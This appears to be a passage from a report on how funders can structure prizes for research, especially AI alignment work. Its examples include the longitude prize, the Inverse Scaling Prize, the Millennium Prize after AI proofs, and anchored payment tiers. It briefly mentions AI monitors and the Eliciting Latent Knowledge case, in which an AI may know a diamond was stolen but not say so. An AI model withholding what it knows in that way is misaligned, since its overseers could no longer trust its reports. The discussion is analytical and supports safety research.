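The Act did not specify the method. One candidate was a clock that kept the time of the home port. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so each four-minute difference between home time and local time equals one degree of longitude. To stay within half a degree, a clock could be at most two minutes wrong at the end of the voyage, which over six weeks allows an error of about three seconds a day. Good pendulum clocks were that accurate on land, but not on a rolling ship.

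Parliament left some decisions to a board of commissioners. Half of any reward was due when a majority of the commissioners agreed that the method would keep ships safe within 80 miles of the coast, and the other half after a successful voyage. The method also had to prove "practicable and useful at sea". The commissioners could pay smaller sums for useful methods that missed the three limits, and could spend up to £2,000 on experiments.

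John Harrison, a self-taught clockmaker, worked on the problem for more than forty years, and the commissioners gave him grants from 1737. His fourth timekeeper, a large watch, sailed to Jamaica in 1761 in the care of his son William. After 81 days it was about five seconds wrong, equivalent to an error in position of little more than a mile.

The commissioners refused to pay the full reward. They said that nobody knew Jamaica's longitude precisely enough to check the result, and that Harrison had not declared beforehand how much the watch normally gained or lost each day. They also thought the result might have been luck, which was a reasonable worry. Suppose a poor watch is equally likely to finish a voyage anywhere from ten minutes slow to ten minutes fast. It will finish within two minutes of the right time on one voyage in five, but the chance of it doing so on two voyages in a row is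 only one in 25.

For a second trial, in 1764, the Harrisons declared the watch's daily rate in advance, and astronomers measured the longitude of Barbados separately. The watch was off by about 39 seconds after 47 days, an error of less than ten miles. The commissioners agreed unanimously that the error was well within the strictest limit.

The commissioners still doubted that anyone else could make the watch. A navy needs hundreds of timekeepers, and Harrison had spent years on this one. In 1765 Parliament passed a new Act that promised him half of the £20,000 for explaining how the watch worked and the other half once other watches of the same design had passed a test. Harrison explained it, and his payments for the watch reached £10,000. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, then tested the watch at Greenwich and reported that it couldn't be relied on to keep the longitude within one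 degree over six weeks. Harrison objected to how Maskelyne had run the test. Maskelyne was also a commissioner, and he favoured a rival method based on the position of the moon.

In 1773, when Harrison was 80, Parliament voted him another £8,750. By then the watchmaker Larcum Kendall had made a copy of Harrison's watch for £500, and James Cook was using it on his second Pacific voyage. Cook praised it highly when he came home in 1775.

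AI Impacts lists Harrison as the winner of the prize, while Khan writes in *Inventing Prizes* that nobody ever officially won it. They differ mainly over what counts as winning, since Harrison received most of the money but the commissioners never awarded him the full sum under the original Act. Khan also repeats the historian David Landes's caution that the British reward may not have produced the watch, since Spain, Venice and Holland had all offered large sums for a solution long before 1714 without getting one.

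The dispute arose because the table measured how well one device did on one voyage, while Parliament wanted a method that many ships could use. The Act addressed that need with the phrase "practicable and useful", which was the part that required judgement. Parliament could have avoided much of the quarrel by stating in 1714 how many voyages a method had to pass, who would run the tests and whether others had to be able to copy the device.

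### Paying for software flaws by severity

Software companies now run measured schedules of this kind all the time. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws in its products. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has run one since 2014. The scale that it published in 2019 grades each flaw by what an attacker could do with it:

| Severity | What an attacker could do | Payment |
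|---|---|---|
| Low | Reach a very small amount of data | $617 to $2,000 |
| Medium | Read or change a limited amount of data | $4,000 to $10,000 |
| High | Read or change highly sensitive data | $10,000 to $20,000 |
| Critical | Run code on GitHub's own servers, for example | $20,000 to $30,000 or more |

Grading is fairly easy because GitHub's staff can repeat the attack and see whether the flaw lets an attacker into the database. The grade also closely reflects what GitHub is paying for, which is protection from that particular harm.

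GitHub's ranges meet at $10,000 and $20,000, so a researcher whose flaw falls just short of "high" may lose very little. In the specimen schedule, an insight that falls just short of the middle tier loses $900,000. A funder could copy GitHub and pay between $1 million and $10 million in the middle tier, but the judges would then have to choose a figure within each range, which would bring back some of the discretion that fixed sums remove.

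The scale doesn't cover general ideas. Someone who finds a way to write programs that prevents a whole class of flaws may stop thousands of break-ins, but has no flaw in GitHub's code to report.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022 Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, an AI safety contest with a prize schedule based partly on measurement. Language models usually get better at a task as they grow larger. The organizers asked for tasks at which larger models do worse, since these might give early warning of dangers that grow as companies build bigger models.

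The organisers offered three tiers of prizes: one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 each and up to ten third prizes of $5,000 each, for a total of up to $250,000. Entrants submitted a set of test questions and an argument for why the task mattered. They could try their questions on publicly available models, and the organisers then ran the questions on models that the entrants couldn't access.

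The published rubric had six criteria, each with a stated standard for every tier. Two of them, the strength of the downward trend and the number of kinds of model that showed it, were close to pure measurements. A third was whether the effect appeared again when somebody rebuilt the task from its description. Reviewers had to use their judgement for the other three, which were the task's importance, its novelty and how fully the questions covered the failure the entrant described. A grand prize required the trend to appear in every model tested and an extremely convincing case that the task was important.

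Just under a hundred entries arrived over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes, and the organisers gave no second prizes or grand prize because no entry met the standard for them. They paid out $55,000 of the $250,000. One winning task was to complete a well-known saying with an unusual last word. Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending instead.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google soon tried the eleven winning tasks on a model trained with five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Only four still showed inverse scaling. On six others, performance fell as models grew and then rose again in the largest.

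The organisers measured the trend correctly for the models they had, but in most cases it did not continue in bigger models. If they had promised $100,000 for a steep enough curve, they could have spent the money on a problem that later disappeared. They avoided this by being strict about the top tiers, partly through criteria that required judgement.

### Erdős's price list

A funder with nothing suitable to measure can name a problem instead. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, did this for decades with his own money. He posed hundreds of problems and offered prizes for many of them, mostly between $25 and $10,000. He set larger prizes for problems he expected to be harder, so other mathematicians could treat the amount as an expert's forecast of difficulty. Money seems not to have been the main motive for solving them, and some winners framed the cheque instead of cashing it.

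A price based on a problem's difficulty can be very different from one based on its importance. Erdős paid Endre Szemerédi $1,000 for proving in 1975 that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of every length. The regularity lemma, a tool that grew out of the proof, became standard in the study of large networks and has probably been more useful to mathematics than the theorem. Erdős couldn't have priced the tool, because he didn't know the solution would require it. The solution to a hard problem can also turn out to be useful for nothing else.

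Difficulty also depends on who is attempting the problem. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the problems for which Erdős had offered prizes. The amounts reflected how hard he thought each problem would be for human mathematicians with the methods they had, so they are a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI system.

### The Millennium Prize rules

Each of the seven Millennium problems carries a $1 million prize, and the rules for winning it are much more formal. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), a solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, although the institute can relax this condition if experts advise that the solution is probably right. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute looks for signs of acceptance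 in articles by independent researchers, conferences and other awards. If it finds enough, it may appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine the solution in detail.

The institute doesn't accept solutions directly because, according to its rules, a plausible one would be "effectively unmissable". This spares it from reading thousands of bad proofs, which any funder who accepts submissions should now expect. The rule works because the problems are so famous that other mathematicians will read a serious attempt without being paid to. A new alignment idea worth $100,000 has no such audience.

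For five of the problems, the rules also provide for a counterexample that exploits a quirk in the wording and leaves the real question open. The institute can then pay a small award from other funds and keep the $1 million for the reworded problem.

Despite the precise targets, the institute has wide discretion. It alone decides whether a solution is complete, whether mathematicians accept it and who deserves the credit. It does not have to explain its decisions, and its deliberations normally stay secret for fifty years. A disappointed claimant has little protection beyond the awkwardness Hanson expected judges to feel about refusing an obvious winner.

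The institute has awarded the prize only once. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. The institute announced his award in 2010. He turned it down, and the money went to support young mathematicians.

### AI solutions to the Millennium problems

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved two more of the seven problems and half of a third.

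The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that they don't. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and found a fluid motion whose speed becomes infinite at a point. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, which is more than the $1 million prize. OpenAI said it would not claim the money.

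The official problem comes in four versions, any of which would settle it. Two require a proof that fluids always stay smooth without an outside force. The other two require an example of breakdown and allow a smooth outside force. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI proved the versions about breakdown, and its method depends on the outside force. Scientific American points out that this solves the problem as written but not the question many experts have in mind, which is whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. Nobody knows whether the method extends to that case.

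The rule about quirks of wording doesn't help here because it covers only the five problems for which a counterexample would be a surprise. The rules treat an answer to Navier–Stokes in either direction as an ordinary solution. The institute could still decide that the official question has not had a satisfactory answer, but that would be hard to defend because its own description permits the force. This problem arose even though an expert wrote the description with great care, so a funder who names problems in a younger field, where people disagree about the basic terms, should expect more such surprises.

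On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI system. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, forty hours a week, would take more than two years. Computer checks have confirmed the proof, so the hypothesis is true, but so far very few people could explain why.

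The partial solution concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside the atomic nucleus. The prize requires a proof that the theory is mathematically sound in four dimensions and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI released a proof of the first part in October, and a committee of five outside experts, including Michael Douglas and David Gross, accepted it in November. The second part remains open. Under the institute's rules, only a complete solution can win, so the first part earns nothing by itself, although the institute may include earlier contributors when it makes an award. A schedule with several tiers could have offered a separate prize for the first part.

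### What the Clay Institute has said about AI proofs

The institute has not decided whether a proof found by AI can win. Its rules refer to awarding a prize to a "person" or to several solvers, but they don't cover whether somebody who directed an AI system counts as the solver.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that evaluation would be "deliberately unhurried". The institute's longer *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance and said that reaching the "required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It acknowledged that the rules date from a time when computer checking was far less developed, but said that the principles behind them, concerning both correctness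 and the acceptance that comes from understanding, still held.

IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026) reports that Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said the institute will pay nothing until mathematicians have extracted enough knowledge in a form humans can understand. He also said it had not decided who should get the credit.

The 2018 rules require general acceptance but do not mention human understanding. When only people wrote proofs, acceptance implied understanding, because mathematicians accepted a proof after enough of them had followed it. Now a computer check can lead mathematicians to accept a result without anyone following the argument. The institute is choosing to read acceptance as including understanding, which its rules give it the power to do. This reading seems faithful to the purpose of the prizes, but a claimant who had relied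 on the text alone would have reason to feel, much as Harrison did, that the requirements had changed.

The two-year wait gives the institute time. Even if a suitable journal had published the Riemann proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not make the award before November 2028.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners argue that AI companies treat solving problems as the goal, when it is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers, released without proper explanation, will damage this process.

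The first AI solutions give them some support. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians said they weren't learning much from it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working with Alpöge on related equations, called the first AI-written proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read".

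But two weeks is a short time. Mathematicians took several years to digest Perelman's proof, even though a human wrote it for human readers. The Riemann proof also shrank within days. By 25 November there was a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer.

A named problem can also be valuable to people who fail to solve it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He got nowhere near a proof, but he discovered that if you take the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those results, and repeat once more, you always get 6. A prize pays nothing for discoveries like this, and people may make fewer of them once a machine has solved the problem.

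In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that what counts as understanding has changed many times. His example is finding longitude, which once took exceptional skill and attracted great rewards. Nobody regrets that a satellite receiver now does it for us.

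M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, gives the stronger reply. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities and journals have rewarded people for output for decades. He says it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

Doğan concedes the medallists' main point in reply, but places the responsibility on whoever designs the rewards. For a prize funder, the answer then depends on what the money is meant to buy. A captain can use a watch to find the ship's position without understanding how the watch works. Similarly, a proof that software can't leak its users' data is useful even if nobody has read it, provided that the formal statement matches what people care about. A funder who wants a better way of thinking about alignment gets much less from an answer that nobody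 can follow. Such a funder can require that people understand the solution, as the Clay Institute has in effect done, but judges then have to decide when they do.

### Naming the wrong target

A funder may also name a problem that later looks less important. In 2022 the Future Fund gave examples of alignment problems that might deserve large prizes. One was "reverse engineering 100% of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet", as quoted in an investigation by Rethink Priorities that year. The Future Fund's page has since disappeared.

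GoogLeNet is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It has roughly seven million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, and is tiny by current standards. Reverse engineering it would mean explaining what every part does and how the parts together recognise a dog or a bus. Interpretability researchers had already explained some parts, such as units that respond to curves, so explaining the whole network looked like a natural next step. If people could fully explain a small network, they might learn to check a large one for hidden aims.

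Judges would have needed to decide what counts as an explanation, even though the target sounds precise. They could have asked for a description that predicts the network's output on every image, but an exact copy of the network would do that without explaining anything. If they had asked for something a person could understand, they would have had to judge whether a given explanation met that standard, which is the question the Clay Institute now faces with 17 million lines of Lean.

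Four years later, Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, is moving away from the goal of fully explaining neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team is turning to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in its monitors, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

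The Future Fund's target may still have been reasonable. Lindsey describes one team's priorities, which partly reflect how little time the team thinks it has, and fully explaining a small network might still teach researchers a great deal. But a large prize announced in 2022 would have kept drawing people towards complete explanation while partial methods became more useful. It also would not have paid for the text-based tools, however valuable they proved.

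An unclaimed prize can do harm even though the funder pays nothing, because researchers may waste years on a poor target. If fifty people each spend two years on one, and their time is worth $150,000 a year, the field loses $15 million of work.

Rethink Priorities suggested that, before launching a prize, a funder should check that nearly all alignment researchers accept the question, survey potential entrants, and ask a committed sceptic to attack the wording. These steps would catch many bad questions, but the GoogLeNet target might well have passed them in 2022, when full explanation was a respectable ambition. Rethink Priorities also considered running contests in cycles, so that the questions could change with the field's priorities. That would limit the damage from a poor target, but a researcher who needs four years to solve a problem has little reason to start if the prize may disappear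 after two.

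## Defining tiers by comparison with past breakthroughs

A funder that can't name the discovery it wants can still name past discoveries it would have been glad to pay for. In an anchored schedule, each tier has an anchor, a past work that sets the minimum importance for that tier. Judges compare a new insight with the anchors, and the funder pays the sum for the highest tier whose anchor is no more important than the insight. In the specimen schedule, the funder would replace "10 to 100 units" with "at least as important as" a particular paper. The new insight can be on a different subject from the anchor.

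### Building the schedule

The funder should first write down what "important" means, because every later step depends on it. A paper might matter because it changed what other researchers did, or because it made AI systems safer, and these two standards can rank the same papers in opposite orders.

The next step is to choose candidate anchors that the judges know well and that none of them wrote. Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen (2016), in *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications*, asked about 2,000 researchers to compare papers in pairs. Most preferred their own papers to the most cited papers in their field. Between two top papers in their field, they only mildly favoured the more cited one, even when it had hundreds of times more citations. When both papers were their own, they consistently chose the more cited one. A funder therefore can't expect citation counts to match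 expert opinion, and shouldn't ask judges to compare a new entry with their own work.

Judges then rank the candidates by comparing them in pairs, which takes 15 comparisons for six candidates and 45 for ten. Scientists are willing to make such comparisons. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* describes a 2018 survey in which Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked physicists, chemists and life scientists to choose the more important of two Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in their own field. Physicists tended to choose discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape. "Worth a Nobel Prize" is therefore a poor anchor by itself, because judges who think of discoveries from 1925 will set a higher bar than judges who think of discoveries from 1985.

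Sometimes a majority of judges will rank A above B, a majority will rank B above C, and a majority will rank C above A. The judges are then probably using different ideas of importance, and the funder should define importance more clearly or drop one of the three works.

Putting the anchors in order doesn't show how far apart they are. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a scale, gives each work a strength *s* and assumes that

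chance that a judge prefers A to B = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If 75% of judges prefer A to B, A's strength in the model is three times B's, and if 90% do, it is nine times B's. This ratio measures how reliably judges can tell the works apart, not how much more one is worth. If every judge agrees that A is slightly better than B, the ratio is infinite.

Since the payments depend on relative value, the funder has to ask judges directly how many insights like B they would give up to keep A. The answers are easy to check for consistency. A judge who thinks A is worth five Bs and B is worth four Cs should think A is worth 20 Cs. If she says eight, her estimates are too rough to support narrow tiers.

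Tenfold gaps between tiers leave room for errors of this size. The physicist Ginzburg recalled that his colleague Lev Landau jokingly sorted physicists into classes, with those in the second class having achieved a tenth as much as those in the first. Landau put Niels Bohr and Paul Dirac in the first class and Albert Einstein in class 0.5. Half a class is a factor of the square root of ten, so Landau's grades implied that Einstein had achieved about three times as much as Bohr. A threefold difference is much harder to defend than a tenfold one.

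Once the anchors are in order, judges can place a new insight quickly by comparing it with the middle anchor, then with the middle anchor of the half that remains, and so on. With seven anchors, this takes only three comparisons, but a mistake in the first puts the insight in the wrong half. Comparing the insight with all seven takes longer, but a single mistake moves it by only one place. The funder can use some anchors as tier boundaries and the others just to help judges find the right position.

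### What juries can and can't agree on

The psychological case for anchors comes mainly from research on juries. In American courts, a jury can order a company that behaved very badly to pay punitive damages on top of compensation, and the amounts vary widely. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, tested whether people disagree about how badly a company behaved or only about how to express that in dollars.

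A companion article for lawyers, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), *Assessing Punitive Damages*, gives the details. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county. Each person read ten short accounts of customers suing companies over injuries. The researchers varied the size of the company and, in some accounts, the severity of the injury, making 28 versions in all. On scales from 0 to 6, one group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely the company deserved to be punished. A third group set punitive damages in dollars.

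The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each case and taking the median. They did this repeatedly for all 28 cases and measured how well one set of verdicts matched another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The punishment ratings scored 0.89 and the outrage ratings 0.87, but the dollar awards scored only 0.42. In one case, 95% of the simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million. Men and women, rich and poor, and people of different races ranked the cases almost identically by how much punishment the defendant deserved.

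Sunstein and colleagues blamed the dollar scale, which has no upper limit and no reference point. The same thing happens when people rate the loudness of sounds with any numbers they like. One listener may rate a sound 10 and a louder one 25, while another rates them 200 and 500. Both think the second sound is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers are far apart. Psychologists prevent this by playing a reference sound, called a modulus, and telling everyone what number to give it. An anchor would serve the same purpose for rating importance.

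They also found that awards were more reliable when juries gave only a punishment rating and a fixed formula, based on the answers of everyone in the sample, converted the rating to dollars. These awards were closer to the whole sample's median award than the amounts juries chose themselves. In the typical case, the error was more than twice as large when juries chose the dollar amount. A fixed schedule of prizes works the same way, since judges choose the tier and the schedule sets the amount.

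The experiment compared dollars with a scale that had fixed ends and verbal labels, so it didn't test anchors directly. In a closer test by Michael Saks and colleagues, which Sunstein and colleagues cite, people set damages for pain and suffering. Their awards varied much less if they first saw the awards in four similar cases.

Sunstein and colleagues then proposed a procedure much like an anchored schedule. Jurors would receive about ten example cases and decide whether the new case was worse than each of them. Its score would be the number of less serious cases plus one. The researchers warned that whoever chose the examples could steer the results, because an ordinary wrong would rank low among ten appalling ones. A prize funder could do the same by using only landmark papers as anchors. The prizes would then be almost impossible to win, even though the advertised sums had not changed.

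These results only partly carry over to research. An anchor can help judges who agree about importance but use different numbers, but not judges who disagree about which work matters more. The jurors mostly agreed because they shared a sense of how companies should treat customers, and alignment researchers may have much less in common. The agreement also depended on having 12 people on each jury. By the usual formula for averages, a score of 0.89 between juries of 12 implies only about 0.73 between panels of four, which is a more realistic size for a prize.

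The simulated jurors never spoke to one another either. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later study in which about 3,000 people discussed cases in small groups. In 27% of cases, the group's award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand. One group whose members had started between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $50 million. Discussion also made severe groups' punishment ratings more severe and lenient groups' ratings more lenient. Prize judges should therefore write down their comparisons before they meet.

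Exxon paid for the 1998 study while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The company stood to benefit from a finding that such awards are erratic, but the explanation fits decades of earlier work on how people rate lights and sounds.

### The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize

The closest real case to an anchored schedule is a contest the Future Fund announced in September 2022. The fund expected its beliefs about AI to guide hundreds of millions of dollars in grants and wanted people to challenge those beliefs. Nick Beckstead, who then worked there, published the fund's probabilities for three claims and offered money to anyone whose published analysis changed those probabilities by enough.

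| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

The fund also used anchors for two smaller prizes of $200,000 each. One was for an analysis that became the new standard reference on any of the three questions, even if it didn't change the fund's probabilities. The fund named five past works that would have qualified, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on the risk from AI systems that seek power. The other prize was for the standard critique of the fund's position. For this one, the fund named three works that "might have qualified",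 including one by Hanson from 2011, so critics had a less definite standard than supporters did.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive was one of the five named works, and she had since published an update to it. The fund explained in a footnote that an update like hers would not win just by being better than the original, because the new content had to deserve the prize by itself. Without such a rule, somebody could exploit any anchored schedule by copying an anchor, correcting one mistake and claiming the money.

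The fund also guaranteed $50,000 to each of the three analyses that most informed its thinking, and $15,000 to each of at least three others. It would make the decisions itself, without promising to read every entry or explain its choices. As a check, the forecasting company Good Judgment would appoint a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting near-term events. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, it could make the fund pay the entrant at least $200,000.

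The fund collapsed before the contest's deadline, and Open Philanthropy later ran a smaller contest with similar aims. The rules still drew useful objections.

### Paying to change one funder's mind

One reader thought it strange to spend so much on changing a single person's views instead of rewarding arguments that would persuade many people. The prize did depend on one person's views, since a footnote explained that the probabilities were Beckstead's own. Beckstead answered that the fund wasn't presenting itself as an authority, and that it focused on its own probabilities because it thought it would learn the most that way.

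That is a good reason for a funder who wants advice, but a change in one person's beliefs is a poor measure of what an insight is worth. An argument that Beckstead had already heard and accepted would earn nothing, while a funder who had never heard it might pay $500,000, which makes the valuation arbitrary from the researcher's side.

Entrants also struggled to guess what would change his mind. One pointed out that academics had already criticised the forecasts the fund relied on, apparently without changing its views, and wanted to know why before writing more. Others replied that some of those reviews had objected to false precision without showing that the forecasts were too high or too low. Beckstead referred entrants to Carlsmith's report, which breaks the risk into steps and gives a probability for each, so a critic could choose a step to dispute.

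The prizes also left out some conclusions that should have mattered to the fund. In its announcement, the fund raised the possibility that it was right about AI's importance but was working on the wrong parts of the problem. A reader noticed that proving this would win none of the large prizes, and neither would showing that another cause was more important than AI.

For example, the same reader argued that cutting the estimated risk from 15% to 1.5% would make spending on alignment about a tenth as worthwhile, and so would showing that alignment would cost ten times as much to solve. The argument about cost might be much easier to establish, but only the argument about risk could win. The fund replied that the contest was an experiment and that it had started with questions it could explain and judge fairly cleanly. An anchored schedule could have covered both arguments, because judges can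 compare an essay about cost with Carlsmith's report about risk, although they would have found this harder than checking whether a probability had moved.

Another reader suggested paying in proportion to how far an essay shifted the fund's view. With fixed thresholds, two essays might each move the fund halfway to one, leaving it unclear who should win. Someone with evidence on both sides would also do better to hide what supported one side. The fund's rules partly dealt with the first problem by letting it share a prize among entries that together crossed a threshold.

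A reply to this suggestion defended the steep steps, arguing that a shift a tenth as large changes about a tenth as many funding decisions and improves each by about a tenth as much, so it is worth roughly a hundredth as much. If a full shift is worth $500,000, a tenth of one is worth $5,000, not $50,000. The reply seems right about small shifts, but the incentive to hide evidence remains.

### Comparing a new idea with a proven one

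Judges comparing a new idea with an anchor know the anchor's later impact but have to guess the new idea's. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which looked better. They used about 900 of these answers to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. A panel that year might have called it a neat trick. Five years later OpenAI used a descendant of the method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT.

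People also tend to think that whatever happened was likely all along. Sunstein and colleagues report an experiment in which people judging an event beforehand gave it a probability of 37%, while people who knew it had happened gave it 71%. Judges with the same bias would think an anchor's importance had been obvious from the start, and would mark down a new idea whose importance isn't obvious.

The wording of the comparison can make this worse. Suppose a new idea has a 10% chance of being worth 500 units and a 90% chance of being worth 5. Its average value is 54.5 units, well inside the $1 million tier. But if judges ask whether it is as important as an anchor worth 10 units, the answer is "probably not", and it earns $100,000. A funder who wants to encourage risky work should ask judges to estimate the average value, or wait until the result is known.

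Judges could instead compare the new idea with the anchor as it looked when it first appeared. But many other papers looked just as promising at the time and led nowhere. If only one in twenty papers that looked that promising became a landmark, an equally promising new idea is worth about a twentieth of the anchor.

### When experts dispute the anchor

RLHF would be an obvious anchor because so many AI companies use it, but some people in the field think it did more harm than good. They argue that it made AI products more useful and so attracted money for building stronger models. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano stands by his reasons for working on it and finds the arguments for overall harm unpersuasive. He adds that improving RLHF doesn't automatically count as progress on alignment.

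In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have. A defender replied that ChatGPT had this effect because people had underestimated language models, and that they would soon have realized this anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. The defender also thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. The critic doubted this, because RLHF is more flexible and gives developers finer control over what a model says.

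The two sides disagree about whether RLHF's value is positive. If it is negative, RLHF can't set the minimum for a tier, because any harmless idea would be worth more.

People disagree about conceptual work too. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes Christiano as the most respected alignment researcher in most circles and credits him with useful ideas. But it is very sceptical of his later mathematical work, arguing that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments.

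A funder can reduce the problem by naming several past papers as anchors for each tier and asking whether the new insight matches most of them. One judge's low opinion of one paper would then matter less. The funder could also drop any anchor the judges disagree about, but in a young field that might leave only papers that challenged nobody's views. It may be better to take a side on the disputed papers and say so, since researchers who disagree can then look for funding elsewhere.

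### Discoveries that were about to happen anyway

A prize schedule that pays for counterfactual value has to discount both new insights and the past breakthroughs that define its tiers if others would soon have made the same discoveries. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 with rivals perhaps a year behind them, so the counterfactual value of one of the most famous results in biology may be only the value of having it a year earlier.

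The effect can reverse the ranking of two insights. Suppose one idea is worth 20 units a year to its field, but a rival would have found it six months later. Its counterfactual value is 10 units. Another idea is worth only 4 units a year, but nobody else would have found it for ten years, so its counterfactual value is 40 units. Most judges would call the first idea more important unless the rules included a reminder to consider the rival.

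In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* (2024), John Wentworth recommends that researchers study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. A commenter objected that these are hard to identify unless people ignored them for a long time, as they did with Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance. Mendel published in 1866, and several scientists rediscovered the laws independently in 1900. The long delay shows that he was far ahead of everyone. But his paper may have made little difference, since the rediscoverers didn't need it.

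A funder could separate the two judgements by having judges first compare the insight with the anchors as though nobody else would ever have found any of them, then reduce its value if there is evidence that a rival was close. Judges would then have to estimate a rival's progress only for the new insight, not for every anchor as well. The reduction may grow over time, because if AI agents can search through many ideas for little money, rivals will less often be ten years behind.

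### Work that resembles the anchors

Researchers will treat the anchors as hints about what the judges like. The Future Fund seems to have expected this. Its list of qualifying works included a book and a long series of essays, but it said it would prefer "a brief but persuasive argument". Any estimate of how strongly anchors would pull research towards their own style would be a guess.

Delaney sees a similar danger in interpretability prizes that name a particular approach, because the field may have moved on within a year. Delaney's example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into meaningful parts, which has lost favour. An anchor from a fading approach should do less damage than a prize for that approach, since other work can still win. But a student may still play safe and choose a project that resembles the anchor.

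The funder could choose different kinds of work for the same tier, such as a new training method, an argument that a method fails, and a way to measure a danger, though different kinds of work are harder to compare. A sentence explaining why each anchor qualifies would also help. For example, the funder might say that a paper is on the list because it gave other researchers a clear problem to work on, not because of its length or mathematics.

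### One insight in two tiers

The definition of importance can change the payment tenfold even when the judges agree on all the facts. Two real works can serve as anchors, the 2017 paper that led to RLHF and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* asks how to make an AI system tell people what it knows when they can't check the answer. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows the diamond in place. The system may know that the diamond is gone, but training it to give answers that look right to people won't necessarily make it say so.

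In a hypothetical case, a researcher proves that using one AI system to check another fails in a particular way when both learned from the same data, and shows how to choose the data to avoid this. One funder defines importance as how much a work changes what AI developers and researchers do, and another as how much it helps people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The values below are invented.

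| Work | Units for changing what people do | Units for helping people supervise AI |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF paper | 300 | 5 |
| *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | 3 | 90 |
| New insight | 6 | 60 |
| Payment for the new insight | $100,000 | $1 million |

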